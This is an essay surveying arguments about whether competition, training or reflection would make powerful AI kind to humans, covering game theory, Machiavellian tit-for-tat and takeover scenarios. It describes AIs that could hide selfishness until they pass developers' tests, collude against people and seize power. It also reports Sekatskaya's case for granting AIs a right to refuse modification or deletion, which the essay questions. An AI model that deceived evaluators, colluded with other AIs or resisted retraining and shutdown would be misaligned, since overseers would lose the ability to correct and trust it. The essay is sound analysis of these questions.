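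The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligent system with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however capable it was of moral judgement. That fits Omohundro's reasoning, since the chess robot could understand why people like checkers and still refuse to let anyone add checkers to its goal.

### Would wealth make machines generous?

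Another argument for cooperation starts from the fact that the more someone has, the less they benefit from a little more. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, imagines pairs of equally skilled hunter-gatherers. In one pair, the hunter who happens to make a large catch shares it with the one who found nothing. Later their luck is reversed, the other hunter shares in return, and both survive. The pair that doesn't share dies out. Luck matters a great deal for hunter-gatherers, and Vallstrom cites a finding that Hadza hunters of large game succeeded on average only once in 37 hunting days in the wet season.

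Well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so sharing becomes easier as people get richer. Vallstrom predicts that cooperation will grow with wealth and safety, and argues that advanced AIs would be under the same evolutionary pressure. In one of the experiments behind this prediction, rich people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in others, people who could divide a sum however they liked gave away a smaller share as the sum grew, and in some, people lied more readily when there was more to gain. So a rich machine might leave people a field it hardly needs but be much less generous with a planet's energy supply.

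Repayment also gives a much richer machine little reason to share. Suppose benefit equals the natural logarithm of what someone owns, and a machine with 1,000 units gives 10 to a person who has 10. The gift lowers the machine's benefit by about 0.01 and raises the person's by about 0.69, so the gain is 69 times the loss. If the person later returns the 10 units, the person loses 0.69 and the machine gains only 0.01. Sharing works for the hunters because each of them is sometimes the unlucky one. If the machine is never unlucky, it loses very little by giving but also gains very little in return, and competition would favour a machine that avoided even that small loss. Some goals don't have diminishing returns. For a machine whose goal is to have as many computers as possible, the thousandth may be worth as much as the first.

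### Cheating when nobody can tell

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) describe three ways greater intelligence could make a machine kinder to people. The machine might help people because this serves its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

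*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox explained some of the reasons. A machine that helps people as a means to something else will do so only while they can monitor, punish and reward it, and they may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. A superintelligence is also unlikely to value human welfare by accident. Humans can survive in only a very narrow set of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would leave no room for us. Fox also doubts that such a machine would gradually adjust its goals towards kindness, because it would lack the competing desires that change people's minds.

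A lasting disposition to cooperate sounds more promising, because it resembles the guilt in Frank's theory. But a machine that can rewrite itself may be able to remove that disposition, so it would need a way to make the disposition permanent and to prove to its partners that it had done so.

Cannon agrees that people shouldn't rely on benevolence to emerge by itself, but he thinks Fox dismisses the possibility too quickly. Computer programs already balance competing goals. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show the limits of kindness that depends on usefulness, and Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is growing. That is a fair point about people, who can care about creatures that give them nothing in return. But animal rights campaigners appeal to sympathy that their audience already has, and the dispute is about whether machines would have any.

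Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a problem that arises even between equals. They argue that, in evolutionary terms, Machiavellian tit-for-tat does better than either sincere altruism or plain tit-for-tat. A player using this strategy appears cooperative when that benefits it and acts selfishly when it can get away with it. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, sincere cooperators earn 2 per round from each other. If one of them could cheat undetected in a quarter of the rounds, it would earn 3 in those rounds, raising its average to 2.25 and lowering its partner's to 1.25.

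Humans seem strongly disposed to this strategy, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. Human cooperation has survived it, presumably because cheats often misjudge when they are safe and because people are good at catching them. Machines with published code and complete records would have fewer opportunities to cheat, but a very intelligent machine would also be better at recognising the opportunities that remained.

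### When only one side can retaliate

Tit-for-tat assumes that both players have the same options, so that each can respond to a betrayal. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that an AGI might become far more powerful than most humans and no longer have any reason to treat them well.

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a chance of w = 0.5 of another round, equally strong players earn 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A player strong enough to take the benefit of 3 in every round without giving anything would earn 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6.

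No value of w restores cooperation. Taking earns b/(1 − w) and cooperating earns (b − c)/(1 − w), so taking is ahead by c/(1 − w). The gap grows as w rises and the relationship gets longer. At w = 0.9, taking earns 30 and cooperating earns 20. Equals who expect a long future together have a reason to cooperate, but a party that nobody can resist does better by taking in every round, however long the relationship lasts.

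The calculation assumes that the weaker party has no chance to resist. Suppose instead that after each round of taking, it has a chance p of breaking free, after which the stronger party gets nothing more. Taking now then earns an expected total of 3/(1 − w(1 − p)). At w = 0.5, this falls below the 4 from cooperation once p is more than one half. At w = 0.9, a chance of about 6 per cent is enough to make cooperation the better choice. So a small but lasting ability to resist can make cooperation worthwhile again if the relationship is long. Coercion may also use up resources, and if holding the weaker party down took more than 1 per round, the stronger party would do better to cooperate.

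Sotala and Yampolskiy test their objection by looking at people, reasoning that if exploiting the weak is a useful strategy, humans should do it when they have the chance. They cite studies in which people who felt powerful placed less value on those with less power and saw them as objects to manipulate. Powerful people also tended to ignore social norms and to feel less distress and compassion when others suffered. These are only tendencies, and they fit poorly with the finding that rich people returned the misdelivered money. The studies do show that sympathy can weaken with power even in a species that evolved it. But we can't infer from them how a machine would react to power, since it might have no sympathy, or its sympathy might not weaken as it can in humans.

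Economists might reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a machine with enough power could get rid of people and trade with a better partner instead. They quote Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was no longer enough to pay for their feed.

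The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law will protect people. Young people could join together and take the wealth of the old, but they let the old keep it in retirement, and AIs might likewise let humanity retire on its savings. The comparison has a weakness, because young people expect to be old one day and benefit from the same laws, while an AI has no reason to expect to become human.

None of this would stop machines from cooperating with one another. Machines of similar ability can help, refuse and retaliate, which is all that tit-for-tat requires, and they may have methods that people lack. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players who submit programs that can read each other can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma (cited in Ao and Wu, 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*). Each could, for example, submit a program that cooperates only with an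 exact copy of itself. If one player altered a line to cheat, the programs would no longer match, and the other player's program would defect. People have no source code of their own to submit, so they couldn't take part directly.

Hall expects AIs with good morals to keep the others in check. But AIs that can act together against a dangerous machine can also act together against people, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a group of AIs might cooperate to exploit humans. They add that an AI is under pressure to let others inspect it only while it needs them more than they need it.

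### Would a powerful machine keep its morals?

A machine that had come to care about people might keep treating them well after it stopped needing them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks this is possible. AIs could absorb something like the human moral sense from human writing and from their training, and they might also arrive at similar norms by convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved streamlined bodies separately because both have to move through water. Sekatskaya argues that any agents that need to cooperate will similarly find certain norms useful, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. She limits this claim to societies in which cooperation remains mutually beneficial. The rule in her example would protect people only if the machines counted them as members of the group.

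She then asks why an AI that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its moral sense when it got in the way. She compares this to being offered a reward for taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make a person stop caring about babies. Sekatskaya expects people with a moral sense to refuse, even if they were certain that nothing bad would happen to them afterwards, because they judge the offer by the values they have now. An AI that truly cared about people would refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason.

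This is a good answer to the claim that a powerful enough machine would automatically discard its concern for people. But the AI refuses the pill only if its concern is already real, and competition doesn't guarantee that. An agent that had practised Machiavellian tit-for-tat all along would have no reason to refuse, and it might look just like an agent with real concern until someone offered it the pill.

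Sekatskaya believes that an AI's sincere concern can last only if the AI can develop its own character and the law recognises it as an agent with a right to refuse outside interference with its workings. If people threaten to modify or delete it, she argues, it will treat human values as an external constraint and pretend to accept them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise expect conflicting goals to put humans and AGIs into strategic competition that could become violent, and they argue that existing law will make this worse.

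Giving AIs such a right would be risky because much of people's power over a machine comes from being able to retrain it or switch it off. People would give up this power before they could reliably tell real concern from an imitation. Sekatskaya replies that humans can't control a faster and more intelligent agent forever. Even if she is right, it matters whether people give up control before or after they can tell the two apart.

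### What does selection on AI systems reward now?

Companies and their customers also decide which AI systems spread, and they may reward quite different traits from the ones that would help an AI win a contest between independent agents.

Hendrycks expects competition to reward selfishness. As Ao and Wu summarise his 2023 argument, an AI with few moral constraints can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a stricter AI would rule out. For instance, an agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit. Companies and armies that fear falling behind their rivals would be tempted to use the less scrupulous agent. Hendrycks also doubts that kinship and reciprocity, which made altruism advantageous among animals, would do the same among AIs much more capable than people. Since AI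 generations can follow each other very quickly, selection could change AIs far faster than it changed any animal.

Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, reply that people direct selection in the AI market by deciding what to build and what to release. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and AI still met that standard when the two wrote. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. New ideas also pass freely between unrelated systems, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection works mainly on small inherited variations. If developers weed out deceitful and domineering systems, those traits become a disadvantage, however ruthlessly the companies compete.

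Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for killing efficiently would control their reproduction just as fully. They also note that a product can succeed by manipulating its customers instead of satisfying them. Heylighen's example of flattering chatbots suggests how developers could breed a harmful trait that none of them wanted.

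Unlike a dog, an AI might understand what its breeders are looking for. If it was already somewhat selfish, it could hide this and behave well until it passed their tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that this scenario assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become a little more selfish without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

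That is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks, but developers can only select for what they observe. If two systems do equally well in tests but one behaves badly elsewhere, the better one has no advantage. If cutting corners raises the test score, the worse one is more likely to be selected. Because some behaviour is easier to observe than the rest, selection could produce something close to Machiavellian tit-for-tat even if neither system starts out selfish or plans to deceive anyone.

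Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, and that natural selection might then make them dangerously selfish. Even then, selection might not be blind, since intelligent AIs could plan their own evolution. Ao and Wu cite a 2024 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI spreads inside machines that reproduce. In this model, AI that promotes its own spread can become more common while making production less efficient, especially when the AI is not fully transparent.

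Ao and Wu's own model is about whether a scrupulous AI could survive in a market where people choose which AI acts for them. Two strangers play one round of the prisoner's dilemma through their AIs. In their worked example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one. Nobody can see which type the other person is, so without AI, conditional cooperators risk cooperating only if they make up at least half of the population.

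Now each person chooses between a moral AI, which always cooperates, and an unconstrained one, and both people see each other's choice before they act. A conditional cooperator who sees that the other person has chosen a moral AI knows it is safe to cooperate. When nobody uses the moral AI yet, the first conditional cooperator to choose it gains 5 when meeting another conditional cooperator, because they both cooperate instead of both defecting. The same person loses 1 when meeting a selfish person. On average, the choice is beneficial if more than a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators. So a constraint can make people more likely to choose an AI, which is almost the reverse of Hendrycks's reasoning.

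But selfish people can also see the constraint, and they exploit it. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 60 per cent of them use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average, and selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore shrink to a sixth of the population, and by then nobody uses the moral AI.

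This is a rather weak forecast, because the strangers meet only once and have no reputations, and because human preferences may change much more slowly than AI does. But the variations on the model bear on Hall's idea of machines that prove their honesty. If people can identify the other side's AI only half the time, the moral AI becomes worthwhile only when conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population. AI agents can already publish an "Agent Card" that lists their provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how they will behave. A moral AI that occasionally lets its user cheat is slightly more attractive than a strict one, so customers might prefer it, provided that the cheating is rare enough for others to keep cooperating.

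The outcome can be much better if people can walk away after seeing the other side's AI. Everyone can then use the moral AI and refuse to deal with those who don't. Selfish people go along because they would otherwise have no partners, and both types earn 3. Less favourable outcomes remain possible, including some in which selfish people still earn more. The threat to walk away works only because the other side loses by being refused, and a machine that didn't need people would lose nothing.

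## Would training among other agents make an AI kind?

Competition between machines doesn't guarantee real concern for people, but training might be more likely to produce it. A mind repeatedly rewarded for getting on with others could come to value them for their own sake, as a child praised for sharing may grow up to enjoy it.

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes and rejects the hope that training among other agents would make an AI kind. He pieced the argument together from several people's views and warns that his summary may be off. In this argument, a young AI grows up among agents with their own desires, and its trainers reward it for playing nicely with them and penalise it for crossing them. There may be few ways to do well in such a world, and a common one may be to make respect for others' wishes a core goal. Many different training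 runs would then end up somewhere near kindness, so developers wouldn't have to aim for it precisely. The resulting AI might not share human tastes in art or jokes, but it would work with people and let them live as they liked.

There is also some evidence that training among other agents could make an AI kind. Sociopathy hasn't spread to the whole human population. If pretending to care worked as well as caring, pretenders should have replaced everyone else, since they would get the same trust and could abandon their friends whenever it benefited them. But people can often tell who doesn't care about them, and they avoid those people.

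This suggests that caring can benefit the one who cares, but the evidence comes from creatures of similar intelligence who live together for years. That evidence would also be weaker if sociopaths do well when they are rare because other people are then less guarded. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts work and whether AI could have them, knows of no good evidence for that theory. He doubts it because people who live together for years learn each other's character even when they aren't on guard.

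### Trust without kindness

Soares has four objections. The first is that traits other than kindness could also win allies. Kindness spread because kind people left more children, presumably by making allies more easily. Partly adopting other people's values is one way to win allies, but an agent could also build a long record of honesty, just as customers can trust a bank with a good record without thinking it cares about them. It could also make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies straight away.

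Some of these substitutes would protect people better than others. If people could easily read a machine's goals, they could at least anticipate trouble. A record of honesty would protect them less, because a machine playing Machiavellian tit-for-tat would build the same record and stop being honest once it no longer needed that record. A merger between two machines would not protect anyone outside it.

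Byrnes argues more generally that a fully strategic mind can gain at least as much for itself without a social drive as with one, by acting as if it had the drive only when that benefits it. Wanting to fit in, for example, helps people gain allies, but a perfect planner would fit in when it needed allies and not otherwise.

Humans have the drive anyway because they are not perfect planners, and knowing that something matters motivates them less reliably than wanting it. Byrnes compares the drive with pain. People who can't feel pain, because of leprosy or a condition they were born with, are often careless about injuries even though they know the injuries will harm them later.

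An AI halfway through its training isn't a perfect planner either. It might find it easier to care about people than to work out each time whether caring would help it, so it might develop this drive before it could plan well enough to replace it. Further training might then remove the drive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Soares about much of this, finds one version of this worry compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors weren't smart enough to make such calculations, and it has had little time to remove it since, whereas developers keep training a system as it gets smarter. Christiano adds that this would remove kindness only if being kind lowered the system's score. An AI that trains for a long time on tasks that reward ruthlessness is therefore more at risk of losing its kindness than one whose trainers reward consideration.

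Even if a drive survived training, it might still depend on the fear of being caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) weighs both sides and concludes that motives such as pride in one's honesty can survive an extreme power imbalance, but not automatically.

### How much depends on the details of human history?

Suppose an AI did solve the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' goals. Soares objects that people still might not recognise the result as kindness, because so much depends on the details, such as how much of its partners' goals the AI adopts, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and how it protects itself from fakers. A very different mind would probably settle these details differently from humans. For instance, people know to watch for the way power tends to corrupt humans, but a slightly different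 kind of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, and nobody would know what to guard against.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because our ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to reason explicitly about alliances. Aliens who became good at mathematics first might instead have evolved precise instincts about kinship, favouring someone who shared half of their inheritance over someone who shared an eighth, and feeling nothing for a stranger.

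Human kindness also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal before him, played a large part in ending most slavery. They don't think history shows that humanity would have ended it anyway, though they would like to believe so. They conclude that we can't simply raise an AI like a child, because the effects of a human upbringing depend on having a human brain. They wouldn't be shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is much less likely than that to arise by itself in an AI.

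They use the example of a robot arm to answer the objection that kindness must serve some purpose that a machine would share. Human arms are soft and full of blood for good reasons, but these mostly have to do with what evolution could easily build. A metal arm with an electric motor lifts things well without blood.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from this long list of accidents. If many separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some sources of kindness of their own. He also sees no argument that human circumstances were unusually likely to produce kindness.

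Who is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten causes, each with an even chance of being present in a new kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, the chance of getting it is 1 in 1,024. If any one is enough for a little kindness, the chance of getting none is also 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of slavery seems closer to the first case, since they describe a development that one missing belief might have stopped. But their account concerns universal kindness, which is demanding. A weak concern for whoever is nearby seems closer to the second case, and many humans had it long before they had universalist religions.

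An AI would also have sources of kindness that early humans lacked. Christiano points out that developers train AIs in settings where being kind to people is a very good strategy, and train them to imitate people who are known to be kind. Yudkowsky answers this sort of argument by saying that training often produces a love of something that only resembled the target. Evolution "trained" humans to eat well and reproduce, but they invented ice cream and condoms. An AI might similarly learn to love a crude imitation of a satisfied human. Christiano replies that human kindness also arose indirectly, through weaker pressures than an AI faces, and has lasted well enough in a modern world very unlike the one that produced it.

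A reviewer of essays on shard theory raises a different difficulty for Soares. Shard theory holds that a trained mind's values consist of many separate "shards", each of which formed because it led to reward in certain situations. The reviewer agrees that kindness won't simply happen, and that trying to produce it by rerunning the evolutionary pressures on humans would fail, but argues that engineers don't need to rerun them. The accidents of human history affect present behaviour only through the minds they produced, so anyone who understood how those minds work could build the relevant part directly.

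This seems right, and it limits the contingency argument. The argument is quite strong against the idea that kindness will arise without anyone trying to produce it, but for people who are trying, it shows mainly that they need a good method. The reviewer admits that getting an AI to value other agents for their own sake at all is one of the hard parts.

### Is understanding people most of the way to caring about them?

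When someone drops a rock on their toe, people watching often wince. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction grew out of a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors needed to predict each other, and brains are hard to predict, but each of them had a similar brain to use as a template. They came to predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, and the imagined pain was never fully separate from their own feelings.

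An AI can't take that shortcut in the same way. It has no toes, no nerves that signal pain, and no human-like brain to start from, so it has to learn what people are like from scratch. It could then predict accurately that the rock hurts without experiencing anything like pain itself. Soares says this doesn't prove that AIs will lack empathy, but it is one example of how the same rewards can teach different things to minds that work differently. He adds that people who have seen only human minds might wrongly expect other minds to share traits that are particular to humans.

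Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the survey that described Machiavellian tit-for-tat, draws almost the opposite lesson in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). He argues that people simulate each other in nearly every social situation, even trivial ones. When two people carry a table across a room, each normally takes the end that keeps their combined walk short, without needing to speak. A shopper knows not to undress and dance in the aisles because she can predict how everyone would react.

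Sotala hypothesizes that caring about someone adds one component to this existing simulation, an intrinsic reward when the simulated person gets what they want. He has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. The dolls don't interest him much, but imagining her pleasure at a new one makes him happy. Such a drive would partly correct itself, because if she lost interest in the dolls, he would want to know so that he could please her in some other way.

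To follow instructions well, an AI has to predict what people want. So Sotala thinks ordinary progress in AI may supply most of what caring requires, and only the last component would have to be added. He thinks the drive to care is itself simple, though he accepts that evolution gave humans complicated rules about when to feel love and when to feel envy or fear. He also thinks an AI wouldn't need the urges that so often make people untrustworthy.

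The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), adds a reason to think the last step is easier for AI than it was for evolution. Natural selection could not have made humans want to spread their genes for its own sake, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model learns early on what people mean by honesty and harm from an enormous amount of human writing. Training can therefore attach the model's motives to those concepts, though the model could also understand them well and not care about them.

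The main trouble with Sotala's hypothesis is that an agent could learn to simulate others without caring about them. One of his own examples is a servant who hates his master but has to predict the master's wishes to avoid punishment. Confidence tricksters also simulate other people, and are probably better at it than most of their victims. Simulation may be most of what caring requires, as Sotala says, but the remaining component is what distinguishes a friend from a trickster, and Sotala doesn't show that training would supply it.

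A commenter on the essay also doubted that introspection tells us how simple the drive is, since kindness may feel simple only because we aren't aware of the complicated circuits that produce it. The commenter proposed trying to write the drive as code, and considering it simple if a short program captured everything that matters about it.

Still, Sotala answers part of the objection about empathy. He points out that language models simulate people reasonably well, even though they are built very differently from brains. He also suggests that some autistic people, who had to work out explicit models of what motivates others, came to understand other people better than those who relied on intuition. So a mind can probably understand people without using itself as a template, though it is less clear whether it would care about their pain.

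Sotala himself worries that an AI might attach itself to the wishes of one person or a small group, as a young child does to its parents, and care about nobody else. It could then impose their values on everyone, and those values might be cruel. Most people would have good reason to fear this drive, even though it would be real and social.

### Would reflection remove the drive?

Soares's last objection is that an AI is likely to lose whatever kindness it acquires. A capable AI will notice conflicts among its own goals and try to resolve them, and he expects kindness to be "shredded" in the process.

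He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends unkind things when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it might decide that the game theory is correct and replace its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose. Or it might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed something similar in herself might conclude that she should care about distant people too, but the AI might instead stop caring about the person in front of it.

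Soares admits that the specific stories are implausible. He uses them to show that the outcome is very sensitive to how a mind settles its conflicts, and he finds the same sensitivity in people. Some people read a few philosophy books and become committed nihilists. Others enjoy sneering at a rival group but have a slight doubt about it, which over time leads them to stop.

In the last example, though, reflection makes somebody kinder. It supports the claim that small differences can grow, but not that they usually grow in the wrong direction. If we know only that the process is sensitive to small differences, we should be unsure where it ends up. To expect it to end in a loss of kindness, we need a further reason, such as the contingency argument's view that kind outcomes are a very small part of all possible outcomes.

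Like Sekatskaya with her pill, the shard-theory reviewer expects an agent that endorses its own altruism to protect that altruism. The reviewer accepts that there may be a dangerous period when the AI has acquired some kindness but doesn't yet endorse it. An AI with only a weak habit of consideration could be argued out of it. It would therefore be safer if the drive were strong and general before the AI became able to rewrite itself.

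In a subtler version of the objection, raised in an online exchange between Christiano, Soares and others, an AI stops being kind without ever deciding against kindness. It might begin by respecting the wishes of existing people, then come to think that "wishes" or "existing people" were confused ideas, and feel that it had given up nothing important. Similarly, people in earlier ages might have been shocked to learn that their descendants would do nothing for the gods in the sky, but this was because their descendants stopped believing in the gods, not because they turned cruel towards them. Christiano answered that the same would have to be true of humans' kindness, and he doesn't believe that people who had enough time to think would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures.

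### What would an AI's kindness have to consist of?

So far the dispute has taken it for granted that we know what kindness is. In an earlier essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith asks what it consists of. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.)

He starts from a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer that belongs to extremely slow aliens. In this scenario, Fridman would want the aliens' society to be very different, and he could escape and take over. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't just slaughter all the aliens while escaping.

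Carlsmith argues that this restraint is different from wanting the universe to contain the right things. A strict utilitarian, who wants only as much pleasure as possible, would with enough power have a reason to take human bodies apart and use the atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently. Its goal is recognisably human, but it would still kill everyone. Nice agents give some direct weight to what others want, so they would treat the aliens' wish not to die as a reason in itself not to kill them.

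The reverse is also possible. Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, and who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their values are strange, but they are good neighbours. If the sect became the most powerful group on Earth by honest means and left everyone else plenty of space to live in, most of the universe might still end up as paperclips. Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder.

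An AI would then not have to share human tastes to be safe to live with, as long as it respected certain boundaries. But these boundaries raise some of Soares's questions about details again, because someone has to decide what belongs to whom and which wishes count. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same answers. He also warns that boundaries alone could leave a bleak world where every law is intact but there is no love, joy or even consciousness.

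In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith goes further and argues that safe motives needn't be human-like. He imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One is motivated by honesty, and the other by "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty in training but not in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it actually meets, and in a way that leads it to seize power. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough at finding cats even though they make odd mistakes that no person would make.

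Carlsmith thinks the idea that an AI's values must be exactly right matters mostly for an AI that is free to reshape the future. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. That goal leaves more room for error, but he grants that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

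### How little kindness would be enough?

A very powerful AI that cared only slightly about humanity might still spare it, because doing so could take few of its resources. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the figures: Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts.

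Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs. He believes Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he thinks that confidence is unjustified.

An AI that controlled the Sun's whole output and gave up a millionth of it could provide 2,200 times the sunlight Earth receives now. A billionth would still be about twice what Earth receives. With a trillionth, Earth would get about 1/450 of its current sunlight and freeze, but that is still about 480 times the power all human bodies run on, so people might survive in artificial habitats. This fits Christiano's remark that at one part in a billion humans wouldn't have to die, while at one part in a trillion it matters what kind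 of survival one has in mind.

His case rests on humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to observe, who show this slight kindness even to creatures that have no power over them. One example is weak evidence, especially when AI comes about so differently, but it would take strong evidence to rule out such kindness in AI almost completely. He also argues that we don't ask about kindness just because humans happen to have it. Any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, whereas people who predicted that AIs would love art would be choosing that trait only because humans have it. Kindness this slight also takes so few resources that selection hardly acts against it, so even strong competition needn't eliminate it.

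Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If five dollars could satisfy the preferences of all fish, he might pay, but he would rather spend the money helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. People who help the weak usually want to improve them a little too. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky note that even conservationists might eliminate parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked humans might likewise want to remove the parts of them it disliked.

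The same page lists ways in which an AI could care a little and still ruin everything. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that all living things count about equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares take the list to show that only a narrow range of ways of caring would turn out well, though they don't predict any of these outcomes. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

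Christiano replies that helpers normally try a different plan if theirs horrifies the creatures they want to help. I think this is hard to dismiss, given how people behave.

An AI can notice that people don't want to die without having a perfect theory of what they would want after long reflection. Soares partly conceded this point, and came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with badly chosen goals would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

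An AI might not help humans even if doing so took very few of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people don't give the nearest anthill the sugar that would keep it well fed. But Christiano's claim is about the total share of resources that people devote to weaker creatures, which can be well above a millionth even if most anthills get nothing. Farm animals are a more troubling comparison, because they show that slight kindness protects the weak only when harming them brings almost no benefit. People care a little about cows but kill them in enormous numbers for meat.

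That condition might fail early on. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a powerful AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground to build space probes. Leaving the planet alone would slow it down. If it later surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a moving gap and aim its waste heat elsewhere to spare Earth. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that keeping humanity harmless would take much less than a trillionth of the resources of even a moderately advanced civilisation, but allows that a weaker AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict. The commenter also points out that when so little is at stake for the AI, a tiny preference against human survival would matter as much as a tiny preference for it.

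If Christiano is right, humanity has a fair chance of surviving an AI takeover, and partial success in making AI kind is very valuable. But humanity could still be left with a tiny share of the universe's resources while AIs control the rest, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, which is why he wants to avoid one.

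If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, coming close to making an AI kind would do almost no good, and developers can't count on whatever goodwill it has to make up for their mistakes. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that people could conceivably survive, but they consider it very unlikely and expect that most of the ways people might survive would be bad. Neither side thinks people should hand over power to an AI and hope that training has made it kind.

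## What have evolved robots and simple learning agents done?

The arguments so far are mostly about machines that nobody has built. But since the 2000s, researchers have evolved and trained much simpler artificial agents and recorded how they treat each other. These agents had no human writing to imitate, so any cooperation came from selection, reward or a motive that the researchers had added.

### Robots that shared food and robots that hid it

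In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule more precisely than biologists can with animals. It is very hard to measure how much an animal's altruistic act harms it and helps others. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot that pushed an item to the white wall could keep a reward of c or let the other seven robots split a reward of b.

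Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network. The network steered the wheels and determined whether the robot shared. The genes were random at first, so the robots behaved randomly. Robots that collected more reward were more likely to pass on their genes.

The researchers varied c/b, and they varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group. They tried five values of each and ran every combination in 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller, as the rule predicts. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their food, as they had at the start.

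Sharing spread even though the robots couldn't recognise relatives or remember past encounters. The researchers mixed the selected genes from all the groups before forming new groups, which avoided the local competition that can cancel the advantage of helping relatives.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved groups of ten unrelated robots, selecting those with the highest individual scores. The arena contained food and poison, which both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained points near the food and lost points near the poison. It could emit a blue light that the others could see.

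At first the robots emitted blue light at random. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from beside it, and other robots evolved to approach the light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food. After about 50 generations, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

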